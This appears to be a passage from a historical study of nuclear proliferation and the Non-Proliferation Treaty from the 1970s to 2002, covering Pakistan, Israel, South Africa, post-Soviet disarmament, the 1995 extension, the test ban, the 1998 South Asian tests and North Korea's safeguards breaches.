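Three months after the test, American intelligence agencies made their first general forecast of nuclear proliferation since the 1960s. Its summary, now public in the State Department's *Special National Intelligence Estimate 4–1–74*, is gloomier than the CIA's 1963 estimate. The analysts thought that many countries would be able to build nuclear weapons in the 1980s and that the number that did would depend on politics. They expected at least some of the poorer of these countries to pursue the weapons unless the superpowers found a way to stop them. They also concluded that Israel already had the bomb.

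| Country | What the analysts expected in 1974 | What happened by 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| India | Would probably build weapons in secret | No basic decision to build them until the 1980s; no second test |
| Taiwan | Heading towards weapons; could have a device after about five years | Stopped under US pressure in 1977 and again in 1988 |
| South Africa | Would start only if it saw a serious threat, highly unlikely in the 1970s | Had a weapon by about 1980 |
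| Argentina | Even chance of a small arsenal | Secretly built an enrichment plant; no weapon |
| Pakistan | Strong motives, but at least ten years away without extensive help | Able to build a weapon by the late 1980s |
| Iran | Same as Pakistan | Revolution in 1979 halted most nuclear work |
| South Korea | At least ten years away | Gave up its planned reprocessing plant in 1976 |
| Egypt and Brazil | At least ten years away, weaker motives | No weapon; Egypt joined the NPT in 1981 |
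| Japan | Agencies divided; air force and navy intelligence saw a strong chance | Joined the NPT in 1976 |
| West Germany, Sweden, Canada, Italy | Would stay out, whatever countries like India did | Stayed out |

The analysts were right about the rich countries and roughly right about Pakistan's timing. They were too pessimistic about Taiwan and Argentina, and they missed South Africa, which was building a bomb within a few years. The summary does not mention Iraq or North Korea, both of which later ran secret programmes as members of the treaty.

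South Korea and Taiwan are the clearest cases in which a country that wanted the option of a bomb gave it up under pressure. President Park Chung-hee began a secret programme in the early 1970s, after Nixon withdrew about 20,000 American troops from South Korea, and arranged to buy a French reprocessing plant. Canada, which was selling South Korea a power reactor, pressed it to ratify the NPT, and it did so in April 1975. American officials then told Seoul that the French purchase would put at risk the financing of its next American reactor and the wider security relationship. South Korea cancelled the purchase in January 1976.

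Taiwan had been a member of the NPT since 1970. It feared that the United States would abandon it, because Washington was moving towards recognising the government in Beijing. It had a Canadian research reactor of the same basic design as CIRUS and was building laboratories to separate plutonium. American officials made it promise in 1976 to stop, and in 1977 they insisted that it dismantle the work. In 1988 a senior Taiwanese scientist, Chang Hsien-yi, defected to the United States with evidence that the programme was still continuing, and the Americans forced Taiwan to shut the reactor.

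South Korea feared North Korea, Taiwan feared China, and both doubted American protection. Neither was responding mainly to India, Pakistan or Israel. They were also unusually easy to pressure, since they depended on the United States for their defence and much of their nuclear supply.

### Pakistan's route to the bomb

Zulfikar Ali Bhutto decided to seek the bomb in early 1972, more than two years before the Indian test that is often described as the cause of Pakistan's programme. India had just defeated Pakistan in a war that made East Pakistan independent as Bangladesh. The test probably made the programme more urgent. A State Department memorandum quoted by the Los Angeles Times (1992) says that Pakistan began designing a weapon shortly after the test. Bhutto's decision may also have influenced India, because Indira Gandhi had received intelligence about it before she approved the test.

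Pakistan first tried to use plutonium, and in 1974 it signed a contract with France for a reprocessing plant that would have been under IAEA safeguards. American officials spent four years trying to stop the sale. In mid-1978 they asked Pakistan to promise not to use reprocessing technology to make plutonium. The foreign minister, Agha Shahi, called this a "demand that no country would accept". France abandoned the contract that year.

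By then Pakistan had another route. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, had worked from 1972 for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, the British, Dutch and West German uranium-enrichment company. He copied designs for its gas centrifuges and lists of its suppliers, and took them to Pakistan at the end of 1975. He was soon running an enrichment project at Kahuta, near Islamabad. The Netherlands was an NPT member with a strict export policy, but export controls are designed to stop sales and do little to prevent theft.

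Khan's buyers then bought parts in Europe. The trigger list covered centrifuges but not the ordinary industrial components Pakistan could use to build them, such as inverters, which control the electricity supply to the motors. Stewart finds that Britain had information about this buying as early as 1976, but the suppliers had no working forum and took several years to coordinate controls on particular items. He also argues that the Carter administration's focus on reprocessing held back the group's wider work. The United States stopped the French plant while Pakistan was assembling the centrifuge technology that gave it a bomb.

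In April 1979 Carter cut off most American aid to Pakistan under a 1976 law against countries that imported enrichment equipment without full safeguards. According to a State Department cable from this period, published by the Wilson Center, the administration had "reached a dead end" in South Asia. In December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Pakistan became the supply route for the Afghan resistance. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, said that the United States still objected to Pakistan's nuclear programme but "we will now set that aside for the time being" (quoted in Maddux, 2017, *Article Review Forum 68*).

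In 1981 Ronald Reagan's administration persuaded Congress to waive the 1979 sanctions. It gave Pakistan $3.2 billion in aid over six years from 1982, with a second programme of about $4 billion to follow, according to MERIP's *Pakistan After Reagan* (1988). Officials defended the aid partly by arguing that Pakistan would not need nuclear weapons if it had enough conventional ones.

When Pakistan's military ruler, Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq, visited the White House in December 1982, Reagan told him not to assemble or test a nuclear device, transfer the technology, violate international safeguards or reprocess fuel outside them, according to the National Security Archive. Reagan did not prohibit uranium enrichment, which Pakistan was then doing. In 1984 he wrote to Zia asking him to keep enrichment to 5 per cent but did not directly threaten to cut aid, according to the Archive's *The United States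 and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985*. Pakistan exceeded that level. American officials meanwhile wrote to one another that Zia had lied to them.

Congress tightened the terms in 1985 with the Pressler amendment, which allowed aid only if the president certified each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear device. Aid stopped for six weeks in the winter of 1987–88, until Reagan gave the certification on 16 January 1988 and released $480 million. According to MERIP, Congress accepted the certification because the Afghan negotiations were at a delicate stage. Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February 1989. In October 1990 President George H. W. Bush declined to certify, which ended most aid and the delivery of F-16 fighters that Pakistan had already begun paying for.

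Judging by the dates, the Afghan war decided when the United States applied the law. Pakistan did not give up the programme in 1979, when it had little aid to lose, or in 1990, when it already had the means to build a bomb. It is hard to say whether a cutoff in the mid-1980s would have stopped it. Pakistan depended on American money then, but it saw India as a threat to its existence. It also never had the same kind of American defence commitment that Taiwan and South Korea stood to lose.

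### Israel and the bombing of Osirak

Israel kept its side of the understanding with Nixon, at least in public. The American analysts of 1974 had expected that it would neither test nor confirm its weapons unless its existence was gravely threatened. The one possible exception is a double flash that an American satellite recorded over the South Atlantic on 22 September 1979. A White House panel concluded that it was probably not a nuclear explosion, but many specialists still suspect an Israeli test, perhaps with South African help. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Dimona, gave photographs of the plant to the *Sunday Times* in London. Israel kidnapped and imprisoned him and kept its policy of opacity.

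Israel was much less restrained about its neighbours' nuclear plans. On 7 June 1981 its aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor outside Baghdad, shortly before it was due to start operating. Iraq had been an NPT member since 1969, the reactor was under IAEA safeguards, and inspectors had found no diversion of material. The Israeli prime minister, Menachem Begin, said that Iraq intended to use the reactor for bombs and that Israel would not let an enemy acquire weapons of mass destruction. An American IAEA inspector, Roger Richter, resigned and told a Senate committee that the inspections could not have prevented Iraq from secretly making plutonium.

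The UN Security Council unanimously condemned the attack and called on Israel to put its own nuclear plants under safeguards. It imposed no sanctions, and the United States only delayed a delivery of fighter aircraft for a few weeks. A state outside the treaty had bombed an inspected plant in a member state and faced almost no penalty, which made the treaty's promise of peaceful nuclear energy look less secure. Yet no member left, not even Egypt, which had ratified the treaty only four months earlier.

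Scholars disagree about how the raid affected Iraq's programme. Some argue that it removed a reactor that would have given Saddam Hussein plutonium within several years. Others, working from the accounts of Iraqi scientists, argue that the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium and that the attack turned a hesitant effort into a determined one. Iraq greatly expanded its programme afterwards and switched to enriching uranium at undeclared sites. This is evidence against the raid as a way of preventing proliferation, although Saddam also had other reasons to want the bomb, above all the war with Iran that began in 1980.

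The raid also added to fears in South Asia. American officials began to worry in 1981 that India might attack Pakistan's nuclear plants, according to the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*. India did not. In December 1988 the two countries, both outside the treaty, agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations, the kind of attack Israel had made on a treaty member.

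### Did the United States bargain or give in?

*Keeping the bombs in the basement* (Rabinowitz and Miller, 2015) draws on declassified documents and interviews to argue that American governments tried to stop Israel, South Africa and Pakistan from getting the bomb despite the diplomatic harm. When they failed, they bargained to prevent tests, public declarations, the assembly of weapons or the transfer of nuclear material to others. On this account, Reagan's demands of Zia and Nixon's understanding with Golda Meir belong to the same policy. The paper disputes the common reading that the United States enforced non-proliferation against weak allies and excused the useful ones.

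The strongest evidence for this view is that neither Israel nor Pakistan openly tested or declared a weapon in this period. The agreement with Pakistan held less well in private. By the end of the 1980s Khan had begun selling centrifuge technology abroad, although this became known only much later.

Several scholars in Maddux's collection accept the documents but doubt the emphasis. Julia Macdonald suspects that the United States would have gone further, for example by making the sale of Phantom jets conditional on Israel signing the NPT, if these countries had mattered less to it. Leopoldo Nuti writes that "when push came to shove" Cold War strategy came first. The record on Pakistan supports them, since the Reagan administration kept asking for restraint but kept paying when it did not get it. The Arms Control Association's *Israel, India, and Pakistan* also objects that treating these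 arsenals as something to be "managed" rather than reversed weakens the norm for everyone else.

### What had changed by 1990

Sechser, in *Sharing the Bomb*, counts Israel, India and South Africa as having crossed the nuclear threshold by 1980 and Pakistan by 1990. Only Pakistan armed itself chiefly because of another outsider, and it decided to do so before India's test. South Africa was worried about Soviet and Cuban forces in southern Africa and about its isolation over apartheid. Dalton (2026) calls American efforts to limit the spread of nuclear weapons "remarkably effective", with Israel, India and Pakistan as exceptions whose ambitions mostly predated the regime. That timing fits Israel and India better than Pakistan, which started its programme two years after the treaty came into force. The domino effect was real in South Asia but hard to find elsewhere, a pattern that researchers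 later tested statistically.

Until the late 1980s, the outsiders received nuclear help more than they supplied it. China, which had not yet joined the treaty, reportedly gave Pakistan a bomb design and enriched uranium in the early 1980s. Israel may be an exception, since it reportedly traded tritium, which boosts a bomb's power, for South African uranium in the 1970s.

No state left the NPT, and its membership grew from about 90 states in 1975 to about 140 in 1990. But cheating by members was a serious problem that these figures don't show. Taiwan and Iraq both worked towards a bomb while they were members. Iraq is the best case for blaming an outsider for a member's cheating, because it feared Israel.

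Nuclear exporters agreed on rules within eighteen months of India's test, but then let their group lapse for thirteen years while Pakistan and Iraq bought what the rules did not cover. The discovery of how much Iraq had hidden led the group to meet again in 1991.

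## 1990 to 1998: Near-universal membership and the South Asian tests

In 1990 France and China, two of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, had not yet joined the NPT, and neither had most of the countries that had worked on a bomb while outside it. By the end of 1998 only Cuba, India, Israel and Pakistan remained outside. The yearly figures below come from the accession dates listed by the Acronym Institute (2000), a British disarmament research group.

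| Year | States that joined | Members at the end of the year | Among the new members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 2 | 139 | Albania, Mozambique |
| 1991 | 5 | 144 | South Africa, Tanzania, Zambia, Zimbabwe |
| 1992 | 11 | 155 | China, France |
| 1993 | 7 | 162 | Belarus |
| 1994 | 7 | 169 | Kazakhstan, Ukraine |
| 1995–96 | 16 | 185 | Argentina, Algeria, Chile |
| 1997–98 | 2 | 187 | Oman, Brazil |

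Reaching Critical Will's *History of the NPT 1975-1995* gives 140 members for 1990 because East Germany still existed when that year's review conference met. The growth after 1990 looks larger than it was because 20 of the 48 states that joined from 1991 to 1998 were successors of the Soviet Union, Yugoslavia and Czechoslovakia, which had all been members. Eight of the 48 matter most here because they had nuclear weapons or had kept the option of building them: South Africa, France, China, Ukraine, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Argentina and Brazil.

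### South Africa

South Africa is the only country that has built its own nuclear weapons and then given them up. The fullest inside account comes from Waldo Stumpf (1995), the nuclear official who chaired the committee that dismantled them. Government scientists began in 1971 by studying explosives for mining and construction, much the same peaceful purpose that India claimed for its 1974 test. By 1977 the official aim was a deterrent. The strategy of April 1978 had three stages, and in the first the government would neither confirm nor deny that it had a bomb. If Soviet-backed forces threatened its territory, it would secretly tell the United States and perhaps others about the bomb. If no help came, it would consider announcing the bomb or testing one. The government never went beyond the first stage.

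South Africa had six bombs when F. W. de Klerk became president in September 1989. He approved their destruction in principle that November and confirmed the order in writing on 26 February 1990. Technicians began taking the bombs apart that July, and South Africa joined the NPT on 10 July 1991. The last of the highly enriched uranium went back to the atomic energy corporation on the night of 5 September, eleven days before the government signed a safeguards agreement.

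De Klerk told neither the public nor the IAEA what his officials had destroyed. Harvard's Belfer Center points out that South Africa's first declaration of nuclear material did not mention the weapons programme. Stumpf argues that this was legal, because the treaty applies to a state only from the day it joins. IAEA members already suspected a weapons programme and had asked the agency to check whether the declaration was complete. De Klerk disclosed the programme to Parliament on 24 March 1993, and by August inspectors had confirmed that it was gone, according to NTI, an American non-profit.

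Stumpf argues that South Africa gave up its bombs because the threat had receded. Cuba, which had once had 50,000 troops in Angola, had agreed in 1988 to withdraw them, and the bombs had become a liability. The Mail & Guardian's *SA the only country to have dismantled its nuclear weapons capability* (2021) puts more weight on domestic politics. De Klerk feared a right-wing coup and the anger of conservative white voters, so he tied South Africa's accession to that of its neighbours, which let him present it as a regional bargain. Many outsiders also thought the government was preparing for the end of apartheid and did not want to leave the bombs to its successor. These motives are compatible, and all of them come from changes in southern Africa.

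American pressure had achieved much less. In 1976 the United States refused to deliver fuel for South Africa's research reactor, which was under IAEA safeguards, and its 1978 export law also blocked fuel for South Africa's first nuclear power station. According to Stumpf, this convinced the government that joining the NPT would bring no benefit unless it first reformed its racial policies. He had reason to play down the sanctions, but his account fits the dates, since South Africa loaded its first bomb with enriched uranium in November 1979. He also resented that India was treated more leniently. In 1979 the IAEA's members shut South Africa out of their General Conference, which met in India, although India had tested a device and suffered no comparable penalty at the agency.

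### The Soviet warheads, France and China

The Soviet Union broke up in December 1991 and left thousands of nuclear warheads in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. Ukraine had roughly 1,900 long-range warheads, more than Britain, France and China combined. In May 1992 the three new states signed the Lisbon Protocol, which committed them to join the NPT without nuclear weapons. Belarus and Kazakhstan did so by early 1994.

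Ukraine bargained for longer. It wanted compensation for the uranium in the warheads and a promise of protection from Russia. It received reactor fuel, American money and a promise from the United States, Britain and Russia to respect its borders, which they signed in Budapest on 5 December 1994, the day Ukraine joined the treaty. The last warheads left for Russia in 1996. Ukraine would have had great difficulty keeping them because Moscow controlled the launch codes. Russia broke the Budapest promise in 2014 when it annexed Crimea, so the bargain now looks much worse for Ukraine than it did in 1994.

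France and China joined the treaty in 1992. Its 1967 cutoff let them keep their weapons, but joining bound them under Article I not to help other countries build a bomb. France had announced its decision in June 1991, while inspectors were uncovering Iraq's secret programme, and China announced its own in August, when it was trying to end the diplomatic isolation that followed the Tiananmen killings. China did not change its conduct at once. In 1995 a Chinese company sold Pakistan thousands of ring magnets for centrifuges, and in May 1996, under American pressure, China promised not to assist nuclear plants that lacked safeguards.

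### Argentina and Brazil

Argentina and Brazil had rejected the treaty in the 1960s on much the same grounds as India, and each had secretly developed uranium enrichment. They settled their rivalry before they joined the treaty. Military rule ended in Argentina in 1983 and in Brazil in 1985, and the two civilian presidents then visited each other's enrichment plants. In 1990 both governments renounced peaceful nuclear explosions. In 1991 they set up a joint agency that sends Argentine inspectors to Brazil and Brazilian inspectors to Argentina. They also accepted IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. When Argentina joined the NPT in February 1995 and Brazil in September 1998, both were already doing most of what the treaty requires.

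### What brought them in

Regional change explains most of these decisions. South Africa's border war ended, and Argentina and Brazil stopped regarding each other as a threat. The end of the Cold War made it easier to end the border war, but it also left Soviet nuclear weapons in Ukraine. American influence worked on Ukraine, which needed money and protection, but failed on South Africa, which had been too isolated to have much to lose. The three remaining holdouts, India, Pakistan and Israel, still had the armed disputes that had kept them out in 1968.

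The treaty did contribute, by giving governments that wanted it a recognised way to prove, through inspections, that they had no bomb. Its 1967 cutoff also ruled out any intermediate status for Ukraine, so Ukraine had to choose between its warheads and membership. Trade made that choice easier, because in 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed that new buyers of reactors and fuel must accept inspection of all their nuclear plants. France had blocked this rule in 1975 and dropped its objection in 1991. A supporter of the treaty could fairly say that South Africa would have had less reason to destroy its bombs if it could have normalised its nuclear trade without joining.

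These governments joined even though India had tested a nuclear device, Israel was widely known to have an arsenal and Pakistan had the means to build one. Countries whose own rivalries had eased evidently still saw value in membership.

### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Meanwhile, the most serious breach so far had come from a member. After Iraq lost the Gulf War, the UN Security Council passed Resolution 687 on 3 April 1991, which required Iraq to give up all its nuclear-weapons work. Over the following months, inspectors found that Iraq, a member since 1969, had been pursuing several enrichment methods. One, which the United States had used in the 1940s and later abandoned, separated uranium isotopes with electromagnets. Part of the work took place at Tuwaitha, a research centre that IAEA inspectors had been visiting about twice a year. Iraq had not declared the buildings it used,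 and the inspectors had not asked to see them.

Inspectors had checked the sites and material that states declared but had done little to establish whether the declarations were complete. The IAEA could already legally demand "special inspections" elsewhere, but it had not used that power to look for undeclared plants. North Korea's dispute with the agency in 1992 and 1993 raised the same problem. South Africa's case was more encouraging because its government let inspectors work through old production records and visit any site they wished, though Stumpf warns that checking the declaration was difficult even with full cooperation.

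On 15 May 1997 the IAEA's board adopted the Model Additional Protocol, a supplement that each state may add to its safeguards agreement. A state that accepts it must report on its whole nuclear industry, from uranium mines to waste, including research that uses no nuclear material and the manufacture of parts such as centrifuge rotors. Inspectors may visit undeclared places to resolve questions, usually at 24 hours' notice. They may also take swabs, which can reveal traces of enriched uranium long after the equipment has been moved. The suppliers had closed a related gap in 1992 by controlling dual-use goods, because Iraq had bought many of its machine tools legally from Western firms.

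More than 140 states have since brought an Additional Protocol into force, which is strong evidence that members repaired the rules after a failure. The protocol is voluntary, though, so a government planning to cheat can decline it. Egypt has refused it and says it will not accept further obligations while Israel stays outside the NPT. Israel's absence has therefore slowed the repair in the Middle East, where inspectors most needed wider powers.

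According to NTI, the IAEA's board has found six states in breach of their safeguards agreements: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. All six were NPT members at the time. India, Pakistan and Israel have accepted inspections at only some of their plants and so have much less to violate, which means the list does not show that members are less trustworthy than outsiders. Israel's arsenal was one of Saddam Hussein's reasons for wanting a bomb, but the weaknesses he exploited were in the members' own rules.

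### The permanent extension and its price

The treaty's drafters had given it an initial term of 25 years because some non-nuclear states did not want to be bound forever before they saw how it worked. Members met in New York in April 1995 to decide whether to make the treaty permanent or extend it for one or more fixed periods. The decision needed a majority of all members, 90 of the 178.

The NPT Review and Extension Conference's *Final Document* (1995) records three proposals on extending the treaty. Canada proposed permanent extension and gathered 111 sponsors, including the United States, Russia, Britain and France. Mexico submitted a separate text. Indonesia led a group of 14, including Iran, Malaysia and North Korea, that preferred renewable 25-year terms. The group feared that a permanent treaty would remove the only pressure on the nuclear-weapon states to disarm, because members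 could no longer threaten to let it expire.

Canada's side already had enough votes, but a divided vote would have weakened the result. The conference president, the Sri Lankan diplomat Jayantha Dhanapala, therefore combined permanent extension with two concessions. Members would hold preparatory meetings in each of the three years before a review conference, so that they could question the nuclear-weapon states more often. They also adopted a list of principles, which called for a nuclear test ban no later than 1996 and an early treaty against producing fissile material for weapons. Another principle was that members should supply nuclear goods only to states with full-scope safeguards. According to the Acronym Institute, it was meant to pressure India, Pakistan and Israel.

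The Arab governments wanted something more specific, and fourteen of them submitted a resolution on the Middle East. They then withdrew it in favour of one sponsored by the United States, Russia and Britain. The adopted text calls on every state in the region that has not yet joined the treaty to do so and to accept full-scope safeguards, and it calls for practical steps towards a zone free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. It sets no deadline and does not name Israel, its main target. The conference adopted the package on 11 May without a vote, after Dhanapala announced that a majority existed, asked for objections and heard none.

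Several delegates objected as soon as he finished. Syria's representative said his country could not agree to the extension unless Israel joined the treaty, according to the NPT Review and Extension Conference's *Verbatim Record of the 17th Meeting* (1995). Jordan supported the package but regretted that the Middle East resolution did not clearly call on Israel by name. Malaysia's delegate said that permanent extension lacked consensus, that a secret ballot would have produced a different outcome, and that the nuclear-weapon states now had a "carte blanche". The conference also failed to agree on a joint review of how well members had kept the treaty.

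According to UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, Arab states still say they accepted permanent extension because of the resolution. Canada's proposal might have passed without them, but the sponsors evidently valued their agreement enough to offer the resolution in return. Israel therefore affected the treaty's central political bargain by staying outside, and the three powers that sponsored the resolution took on an obligation they could not meet without Israel's cooperation. In 2010 members declared that the resolution would stay valid until its aims were achieved, and the failure to carry it out has caused problems at review conferences ever since.

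For members, though, the 1995 decision to extend the treaty indefinitely removed the question of renewal. Under a fixed term, every new test or arsenal outside the treaty would have been an argument against renewing it. After 1995 a dissatisfied member had to leave openly, give its reasons and bear the consequences alone.

### A test ban that needs 44 states

The promised Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which forbids all nuclear explosions, opened for signature on schedule on 24 September 1996. Its rule for entry into force was much stricter than the NPT's, which had required ratification by only the three main sponsors and 40 other states. The test ban takes effect only after 44 named states have ratified it. They are the states that took part in the final negotiations in Geneva and had nuclear power or research reactors, and they include India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

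Britain, China and Russia had insisted on this rule because they did not want to stop testing while India, Pakistan and Israel stayed free to test. India objected that the rule pressured it to accept a treaty it had rejected. In August 1996 India blocked agreement in Geneva, where decisions required consensus. Australia then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3, with India, Bhutan and Libya against. India could not block the text there, but the entry rule still allowed it to keep the treaty from taking effect.

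By July 2026, 179 states had ratified the treaty and it was still not in force. Nine of the 44 were missing:

| State | Status |
|---|---|
| India, Pakistan, North Korea | Have not signed |
| Israel | Signed in 1996, has not ratified |
| United States | Signed in 1996; the Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 |
| China, Egypt, Iran | Signed in 1996, have not ratified |
| Russia | Ratified in 2000, withdrew its ratification in 2023 |

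The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty could not enter into force even if all four outsiders ratified it. Five of the nine states whose ratification it still needs are NPT members, and three of those are recognised nuclear-weapon states. Many observers expect China to wait for the United States, and Russia said it withdrew its ratification to match the American position. Egypt links its refusal partly to Israel. The outsiders share the blame for the delay, but the US Senate's vote against the treaty was at least as damaging, because the United States had led the campaign for it.

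The ban has still had an effect. Nearly every country has stopped testing, and from the time the ban opened for signature to the end of 2025, only India, Pakistan and North Korea, none of which had signed it, announced nuclear explosions.

### The tests of May 1998

India said it had exploded three nuclear devices on 11 May 1998 and two more on 13 May, at the desert site it had used in 1974. Atal Bihari Vajpayee, whose Hindu nationalist party had taken office in March, wrote to President Clinton to justify the tests. He referred to China, as a nuclear-weapon state on India's border, and to Pakistan, without naming either. Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, came under intense pressure at home to respond, while Clinton offered him aid and aircraft if he held back. Pakistan tested on 28 and 30 May.

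By strengthening the regime, its members may have pushed India to test while it still could. Jaswant Singh, Vajpayee's adviser and later his foreign minister, argued in 1998 that permanent extension had made the division between nuclear haves and have-nots permanent, and that the test ban would have closed India's remaining option. The argument was convenient for a party that had long wanted the bomb, but it fits the timing. India had prepared a test in 1995 and called it off after American satellites saw the work and Washington protested.

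Diplomats predicted serious consequences when the Security Council met on 6 June. The United Nations' *Resolution 1172 (1998) Unanimously Adopted* (1998) summarises the debate. Japan's representative, Hisashi Owada, warned that the world could drift into uncontrollable proliferation. Robert Fowler of Canada said if the number of official nuclear states could rise to seven, others would want to join them. South Korea feared that a weak response would encourage an arms race beyond South Asia. Ukraine, which had given up its warheads only two years earlier, said it would ask the nuclear powers for a new interpretation of the assurances they had given it if the situation continued.

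These were conditional warnings from governments arguing for a firm response, so they are poor evidence of what the diplomats expected. Fowler's warning applied only if the Council recognised the two countries as nuclear powers, which it refused to do. In Resolution 1172, adopted unanimously, the Council condemned the tests and stated that neither India nor Pakistan could have the status of a nuclear-weapon state under the NPT. It demanded that they stop testing and called on them to end their weapons and missile programmes, stop producing fissile material for weapons, and not export the technology. It also urged both to join the NPT and the test ban "without delay and without conditions". Pakistan's ambassador, Ahmad Kamal, rejected the resolution as unrealistic and complained that other non-members also had nuclear weapons, an evident reference to Israel.

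The resolution contained no sanctions, and Russia's ambassador, Sergey Lavrov, said that those some governments had already imposed were unjustified. An American law of 1994 required Clinton to cut off most aid, arms sales and government credit to both countries and to oppose loans to them from international banks. Japan froze new loans and most grants, Australia suspended all but humanitarian aid, and the G8 countries agreed to delay World Bank loans that did not meet basic needs. Pakistan suffered more than India because it had a smaller economy and depended on foreign loans.

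The United States began easing its sanctions within weeks. In July 1998 Congress exempted credits for farm exports, partly because American wheat growers feared losing their sales to Pakistan. In October it gave Clinton the power to waive other sanctions, and he used it in November, allowing the International Monetary Fund to lend to Pakistan again. George W. Bush lifted the remaining nuclear sanctions on both countries on 22 September 2001, eleven days after the attacks on New York and Washington, when he needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan. Japan followed in October. The main American sanctions had lasted about three years and four months. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan had similarly led Washington to set aside its sanctions on Pakistan two decades earlier.

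The two governments obeyed very little of Resolution 1172. Both declared a moratorium on testing and have kept it, but neither joined either treaty, and both went on building warheads. They fought a limited war in Kashmir in 1999, a year after the Council had urged them to show restraint.

No other country tested in response, and no member left the treaty because of the tests. Brazil, whose objections had once resembled India's, ratified the test ban in July 1998 and joined the NPT in September, four months after the Indian tests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested in 2006, but its programme, like the secret programmes in Iran and Libya, began long before the South Asian tests. The tests probably had little effect mainly because they revealed little. Governments had known about India's capability since 1974 and about Pakistan's since the late 1980s, so any neighbour that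 meant to respond had had years to do so. The brief sanctions were a worse sign for the regime, because future governments that wanted a bomb could see that the penalties for testing might not last.

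## North Korea joins, cheats and leaves, 1985 to 2026

Unlike India and Pakistan, North Korea had joined the NPT, and inspectors had caught it hiding plutonium. It gave notice of withdrawal, took the notice back, left for good in 2003 and tested its first bomb in 2006. Nearly everything known about how Article X, the treaty's withdrawal clause, works in practice comes from this case. North Korea's neighbours include two rich countries that could build a bomb quickly, so it is also the hardest test of the domino effect since South Asia.

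### Six years without inspections

North Korea (the DPRK) joined the treaty on 12 December 1985, apparently to obtain power reactors. Fischer (1997), in *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*, cites widespread reports that the Soviet Union had made membership a condition of the sale. The reactors never arrived.

North Korea continued its own programme at Yongbyon, north of Pyongyang. A small reactor started up there in 1986, and work began around 1987 on a large reprocessing plant that the government called a Radiochemical Laboratory, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*. The reactor ran on natural uranium and used graphite to slow the neutrons, so the country did not need to import enriched fuel or heavy water.

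North Korea's safeguards agreement was due within 18 months but took more than six years. The IAEA caused some of the delay by sending the wrong model agreement. North Korea then refused to sign as long as the United States kept nuclear weapons in South Korea. Other treaty members complained about the delay at the 1990 review conference, without effect. President George H. W. Bush ordered the weapons out in September 1991, and the safeguards agreement came into force on 10 April 1992.

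In May 1992 North Korea declared its nuclear material. It said it had reprocessed spent fuel only once, in 1990, and had obtained about 90 grams of plutonium, far less than the 8 kilograms that the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb. Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and the waste. The mix of isotopes in such samples shows roughly how long the fuel stayed in the reactor. Inspectors can also date the reprocessing from the amount of americium in a sample. Reprocessing removes americium, which then builds up again at a known rate as plutonium-241 decays.

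From July 1992 the IAEA's results contradicted North Korea's declaration. According to the agency's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), the plutonium did not match the declared history of the fuel, and the plutonium and the waste could not both have come from a single round of reprocessing. The agency told North Korean officials that it could not rule out undeclared plutonium, in "grams or kilograms".

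IAEA inspectors wanted samples from two sites that they believed held nuclear waste. In September 1992 they had briefly visited one of them, a building under military control, and they later learned that it had a level below ground. North Korea refused further access, saying that the sites were military and that the agency was using information from a third party. That information included American satellite photographs. On 9 February 1993 Hans Blix, the agency's director general, requested a special inspection, which the agency had never before tried to carry out against a government's wishes.

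Peh and Park (2026), in *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime*, argue that the treaty "worked" in North Korea's case. They write that neither the treaty nor the IAEA can punish cheating, so the job of both is to expose it and give governments a credible basis for acting. The argument is convincing for 1992, when inspectors with a few samples detected cheating of a kind their predecessors had missed in Iraq. It is weaker for North Korea's later enrichment programme, which American intelligence uncovered. The IAEA asked North Korea about the programme by fax in October 2002 and got no reply. The agency has also never been able to verify North Korea's 1992 declaration.

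### The notice of 1993 and the bargain of 1994

North Korea responded to the request for a special inspection by giving notice on 12 March 1993 that it would withdraw from the treaty. On 1 April the IAEA's board found it in breach of its safeguards agreement and referred the case to the UN Security Council. Bunn and Rhinelander, in *NPT Withdrawal*, write that most Council members appeared ready to demand that North Korea stay in the treaty and not build weapons, but China opposed this. Resolution 825 of 11 May only called on North Korea to reconsider and to admit the inspectors. China and Pakistan abstained. On 11 June, after talks with American officials, North Korea "suspended the effectuation" of its withdrawal, one day before the withdrawal was due to take effect.

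For the next year North Korea let inspectors maintain their cameras and seals but not investigate its past nuclear activities. In May 1994 operators at Yongbyon hurriedly unloaded the reactor's fuel in a way that made its history impossible to reconstruct, so inspectors could not tell whether this was the original fuel or whether North Korea had already removed an earlier load and extracted its plutonium. On 13 June North Korea left the IAEA, but this did not end its NPT membership. The United States was preparing for an attack on Yongbyon when former president Jimmy Carter met the North Korean leader, Kim Il Sung, and reported that Kim was willing to negotiate.

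The United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework on 21 October 1994. North Korea froze its reactor, its reprocessing plant and two larger reactors under construction, and promised to dismantle them eventually and to remain in the NPT. IAEA inspectors stayed at Yongbyon to monitor the freeze. In return, the United States agreed to arrange power reactors less suited to making weapons plutonium, totaling about 2,000 megawatts, and to supply fuel oil in the meantime. North Korea did not have to account fully for its past nuclear activities until shortly before the key nuclear components for the new reactors were due.

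The freeze stopped plutonium production at Yongbyon for eight years, which was more than the Security Council had achieved. But the deal left the original violation unresolved, and it offered North Korea, a member that had cheated, two large reactors on generous terms that members in good standing did not get. Builders poured the first concrete in August 2002 but never finished either reactor.

### The breakdown of 2002 and the first test

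In October 2002 the United States announced that North Korean officials had admitted to a secret programme to enrich uranium, which relied partly on centrifuge technology from Pakistan. North Korea later denied making the admission. The consortium building the reactors stopped fuel oil deliveries from December. North Korea ended the freeze, began cutting seals and disabling cameras on 22 December, and ordered the inspectors out five days later.

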